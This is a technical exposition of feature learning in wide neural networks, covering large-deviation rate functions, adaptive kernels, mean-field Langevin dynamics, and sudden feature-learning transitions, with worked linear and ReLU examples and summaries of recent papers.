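In *Beyond NNGP*, Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito describe this limit with large deviations theory. Let h be a list of output values at the training and test inputs. The posterior probability that the network's outputs are close to h is approximately exp(−N I(h)), where I is called the rate function. For τ = 1 and squared error they prove that, up to a constant,

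I(h) = min over K of { ½ Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½ hᵀK⁻¹h + C(K) }.

The sum runs over the training inputs. The first term is the misfit. The second is a squared norm, small for functions that are probable under the kernel K. The third, C(K), is the penalty for having K as the empirical kernel of the last hidden layer. For a Gaussian process, K is fixed and only the first two terms appear.

The formula comes from four facts.

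1. Given the hidden layers, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance K̂/N, which produces the norm term.
2. In a network with one hidden layer, K̂ is an average over N independent units. Cramér's theorem, the large-deviation counterpart of the central limit theorem, gives the cost of an unusual average. In a deeper network, each layer has such a cost given the layer below, and the costs add up.
3. Multiplying the prior by exp(−NL) adds L to the rate function.
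4. A sum of exponentially small probabilities is dominated by its largest term, so averaging over kernels turns into minimising over them.

For a given kernel, minimising over h leaves C(K) + ½yᵀ(K + I)⁻¹y, where K is now restricted to the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The most probable function is then given by the usual regression formula, with the kernel that minimises this sum in place of the NNGP kernel. Unless every label is zero, the two kernels differ, because C is flat at its minimum, the NNGP kernel, while the data term still slopes there, so a small change in the kernel can lower the sum.

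In the linear example, the kernel minimises

½(k − 1 − ln k) + ½y²/(k + 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (k − 1)(k + 1)² = y²k, and the fitted value is yk/(k + 1).

| Label | Adapted kernel | Fitted value | Fitted value with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 2.20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.57 | 9.05 | 5 |

A larger label moves the kernel further, so raising the label from 1 to 3 quadruples the fitted value. Letting the kernel move also makes large outputs more probable under the prior. For an output of 3, the negative log prior density per unit is 4.5 with the kernel fixed and 1.91 when the kernel can move. When the kernel can move, this quantity grows in proportion to the output for large outputs, instead of its square.

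Depth makes the kernel easier to move. For a linear network with H hidden layers and one input, Papagiannouli and colleagues derive the cost

(H/2)(k^(1/H) − ln k^(1/H) − 1).

At k = 2.76, this is 0.37 for one hidden layer, 0.15 for two and 0.10 for three. It falls with depth because each layer contributes only part of the change. With two hidden layers, a label of 3 moves the final kernel to 5.04 and the fitted value to 2.50.

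### Numerical tests of the theory

Papagiannouli and colleagues tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer and one input variable. They first checked the prior by drawing ten million random ReLU networks at each of the widths 32, 64, 128 and 256 and counting how often the output exceeded a threshold. As the width grew, the measured decay rates approached the calculated rate function, which is far from quadratic.

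With six points of a step function as training data, at inputs from −3 to 2, the best kernel differed from the NNGP kernel at every output value considered, including the most probable one. The predicted curve was close to that of ordinary Gaussian-process regression near the data but diverged from it farther away.

The last test compared the theory with sampled networks of width 128 at the input 5, chosen because the two predictions differ more there. The sampler used Langevin proposals with an accept-or-reject test because the strong likelihood made it unreliable without one.

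| Scaling | Mean output | Standard deviation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, T of order 1/N | 1.936 | 0.187 | 0.75 |
| Standard | 1.879 | 1.977 | 0.82 |

The samples in the first row concentrated around the value the theory predicts. However, most of the difference in spread has nothing to do with features, since dividing 1.977 by √128 gives 0.175, which is already close to 0.187. The adapted kernel changes the mean by 0.057, and confirming a difference that small against the spread in the second row takes about 5,000 independent samples. The test is therefore stronger evidence for the predicted concentration than for a practical benefit from the adapted kernel.

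### Each unit as an independent draw

We can describe the same limit without kernels. A single unit contributes only 1/N of the output, so it responds to the average output of all the others and not to any one of them. At equilibrium, the units behave like independent draws from one distribution. If h(θ, x) = b φ(w·x) is the contribution of a unit with weights θ = (b, w), its density is proportional to

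prior(θ) × exp( Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) h(θ, xᵢ)/τ ).

The output f(x) is in turn the average of h(θ, x) under this density, so we have to solve for the density and the output together. Such a distribution is called self-consistent.

In the linear example with label 3 and τ = 1, the remaining error is 3 − 2.20 = 0.80. The density of a unit's output weight b and its weighted input u = w·x is then proportional to exp(−½b² − ½u² + 0.80bu). This is a Gaussian in which both variables have variance 2.76 and correlation 0.80. The average of bu is 2.20, which matches the network's output, as required. At standard scaling the posterior of any single unit approaches its prior, but here the label noticeably changes the distribution of every unit.

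For the ReLU network of the running example, with label 1 and T = 0.1/N, the kernel value at the training input rises from 1 to 2.04. The share of units active at that input rises from 50% to 57%, and the weights of active units spread out along x. The prediction at the training input rises from 0.909 to 0.953. The prediction at the test input falls from 0.554 to 0.535 because the units have become more selective for the direction of x.

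Mean-field Langevin dynamics leads to this distribution. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, speed up time by a factor of N, so that each unit follows an equation with noise √(2λ) dB, where λ = NT corresponds to τ. The output is linear in the distribution of the units, so a convex loss is convex in this distribution, though not in the weights. The noise adds an entropy term, which gives the problem a single solution, so the dynamics cannot get stuck at a worse distribution.

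The proofs came in stages, which Nitanda and colleagues summarise. In 2018 and 2019, several groups showed that the infinitely wide system reaches the solution. Two papers in 2022 added an exponential rate, and Chen, Ren and Wang bounded the error of a finite network at all times. The width that their bound required grew exponentially as λ fell. Later work removed this dependence, and the 2025 theorem combines it with a faster rate in time. For a network of N units,

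free-energy gap at time t ≤ B/N + exp(−2αλt) × initial gap.

The free energy is the loss plus the weight penalty minus λ times the entropy, all per unit. The constant B depends on the loss and the size of the units, and α is a log-Sobolev constant for a single unit when the others are held fixed.

The main weakness is that α can still be exponentially small. With the prior variance held at 1 and the relevant gradients at most 1, the constant for their main example gives a convergence time of about 70 at λ = 1 and about 10⁶¹ at λ = 0.1. They regard an exponential slowdown as unavoidable in general. The theorem also assumes that each unit's output is bounded, which excludes the ReLU and any network with Gaussian output weights. They say a 2024 result covers the ReLU, but with a slower rate.

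The bounds on the predictions are looser than the one on the free energy. For units of size at most 1, λ = 1 and squared error, the bound on the typical error is 0.24 at 10,000 units, while independent units would give an error of about 0.01. In experiments on two concentric circles and on a regression problem, adding units and averaging several separately trained networks each brought the output closer to that of a very wide network.

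*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that most results of this type rely on the system approaching a unique, stable stationary distribution exponentially fast. Networks with several trained layers need not have such a distribution.

### Kernels that change during training

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, by Bordelon and Pehlevan, describes how the units evolve from random initialization. They divide the output by κN instead of N and speed up training by a factor of κ²N, where N is the width and κ sets the strength of feature learning. As κ goes to zero, the tangent kernel stays fixed. According to their analysis, no other scaling with width lets features change in the infinite-width limit.

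For one hidden layer and no noise, a unit with output weight z and weighted input h(x) = w·x follows

h(x, t) = h(x, 0) + κ ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ eᵢ(s) z(s) φ′(h(xᵢ, s)) (x·xᵢ) ds,

z(t) = z(0) + κ ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ eᵢ(s) φ(h(xᵢ, s)) ds,

where eᵢ(s) = yᵢ − f(xᵢ, s) is the error at time s. The errors depend on the average over all units, so Bordelon and Pehlevan alternate between two steps. They simulate many independent units with the current estimate of the kernels, recompute the kernels as averages over those units, and repeat until nothing changes. In deeper networks the equations have extra terms, because the same weights carry signals forwards and gradients backwards.

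Their numerical solutions matched trained networks at a range of widths, depths and values of κ. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR images, the loss and the kernels evolved in nearly the same way at different widths as long as κ was fixed. The main results are for noiseless training, and weight decay and Langevin noise are treated as extensions.

### Adaptive kernels for deep networks

Following units through time takes a lot of computation and may not be necessary to find the final prediction. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive the end point directly. If training runs to equilibrium with noise before the width goes to infinity, the mean prediction is the regression formula with an adapted kernel. They find this kernel by solving a min-max problem over a kernel matrix and an auxiliary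 matrix for each layer. The auxiliary matrix measures how strongly the labels affect that layer. With weight decay but no noise, the end point is again a kernel predictor, now with an adapted tangent kernel. Without weight decay, the trained network still depends on its initial weights, and the formula fails.

For a linear network with one hidden layer, their equation is the same as in the worked example, but with κy in place of y. A network with κ = 3 and label 1 therefore has the same kernel as in that example, 2.76. In deep linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, the kernel's component along the labels grows by the same factor at each layer, so the last layer adapts most.

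The theory was tested on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, using networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units. Both adaptive kernels closely predicted the trained networks' test losses, and at κ = 0.3 they gave lower losses than the fixed kernels. The fixed kernel did better only in a small range of dataset sizes, where the adapted features overfitted because there was too little data.

They also trained a five-layer ReLU network on 1,000 images and compared its kernels with the theory. Here the solver started from the trained network's kernels with noise added, and returned to them. This shows that those kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but not that the solver would have reached them from the data alone.

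*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) extends the Bayesian version to recurrent networks by treating the time steps as layers that share the same weights.

### When features appear suddenly

In the linear example, the kernel changes smoothly with the label, but on other tasks it stays near its prior value until the amount of data reaches a threshold. The kernel can then change abruptly, because a unit that slightly matches the target by chance gets a stronger training signal, which improves the match and strengthens the signal further.

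Göring and colleagues studied this with networks of 512 ReLU units trained by Langevin dynamics. The inputs were lists of 35 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target was the product of four of them. A fixed kernel needs very many examples for such a task. Their simplest model assumes, as above, that each unit responds only to the average of the others. This is approximate at finite width. At standard scaling and infinite width, the model reduces to fixed-kernel regression.

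The model predicts that the network's overlap with the target stays close to zero until the dataset exceeds a critical size, or the noise falls below a critical level, and then rises abruptly. The sampled networks behaved this way, and the predicted onset was roughly right, but their test error then fell much faster than predicted. Only 9 of the 512 units had specialised in the target, with large weights on the four relevant inputs, whereas the model gives all units the same distribution and so predicts a small change in each.

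To fix this, they give each of the 35 inputs its own prior variance, which the model learns. The prior then pulls the weights of useful inputs less strongly towards zero, so those weights grow further. The corrected model closely reproduced the test error over a range of dataset sizes and noise levels, including a region where moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed. They also prove that, in the limit of unlimited data and assuming a slight initial preference for the relevant inputs, the critical noise no longer depends on the total number of inputs. The agreement on test error is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the corrected model has a different prior from the network it describes, and the new prior suits tasks in which few inputs matter.

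In the copying task of Lavie and colleagues, the type of transition depends on whether the attention uses a softmax. With softmax attention, the network attends equally to all positions until it switches suddenly to the copying pattern near 300 training sequences, which physicists call a first-order transition. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the network changes in two stages. Between 20 and 100 sequences, the attention grows continuously from zero and covers all positions equally, which is a second-order transition. The copying pattern appears gradually from about 300 sequences and is clear by 800.

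The theory also predicts how these thresholds scale. For sequences of length S from a vocabulary of V symbols, softmax attention needs on the order of S ln²S training sequences. Linear attention starts to work at on the order of V² training sequences and copies at on the order of S^(3/2)V^(1/2). The measured boundaries followed the predictions as S and V varied, both with Langevin sampling and with Adam, a standard optimiser. For linear attention under Adam, however, Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that reached the lowest minimum. The calculation assumes strong label noise and a very large internal dimension.

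Related thresholds appear in other settings. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds that, for some activations, the best possible learner's overlap with a given feature is zero below a critical amount of data and positive above it. The review *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes work that explains grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted the training data, as a first-order transition.

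### What adaptation gains and what it costs

The gain can be large. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) measure a target's complexity by the prior cost, per unit, of fitting it to a given accuracy, the same kind of number as the 1.91 above. They consider networks of fixed depth with bounded activations, whose inputs are d values of ±1. At mean-field scaling, an infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn a family of targets from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when networks of polynomial width can approximate those targets. Such targets include products of several inputs, some of which provably require more than polynomially many examples to learn with a fixed kernel.

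To prove this, Vaintrob and Hänni show that a few units drawn from the infinite network, with most of their hidden signals replaced by fresh noise, reproduce its function at every input. A wide network can also imitate a small one by making many noisy copies of each unit, which keeps the penalty per unit low. Infinite width therefore adds no learning power of its own at this scaling. The theorem is about the posterior, and they do not claim that training reaches it or that the constants are practical.

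Under this scaling, the posterior standard deviation no longer measures uncertainty due to missing data. In the linear example with 1,000 units and label 3, it is 0.053 at an input orthogonal to x, compared with 1 at standard scaling. The training example contains no information about that input, yet the network predicts 0 there with great confidence. Doubling the width shrinks the standard deviation further without any new data.

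The prior is also strange as a statement of belief. At 1,000 units it gives the output a standard deviation of 0.032, so a label of 3 lies 95 standard deviations from zero. The temperature also cannot match the real label noise at every width, because real noise does not shrink as units are added. If the noise variance were 0.09, matching it at 1,000 units would require τ = 90, and the fitted value for label 3 would drop to 0.03.

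The formulas are also harder to use. At standard scaling, one matrix calculation gives the mean and the variance. With this scaling, even the mean requires a search over kernels, and each step requires an average over simulated units or another optimisation. Only linear networks reduce to simple equations. When there are several competing solutions, as in softmax attention, one must also find the most probable one.

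Standard scaling suits problems where the error bars matter and a fixed kernel describes the function well. Mean-field scaling is the better choice when the network has to learn which features matter. One could also combine them by using the adapted kernel in ordinary Gaussian-process regression, with the output variance and label noise chosen on held-out data. This restores an error bar that does not shrink with width, but it ignores uncertainty about the kernel, which was learned from the same labels.
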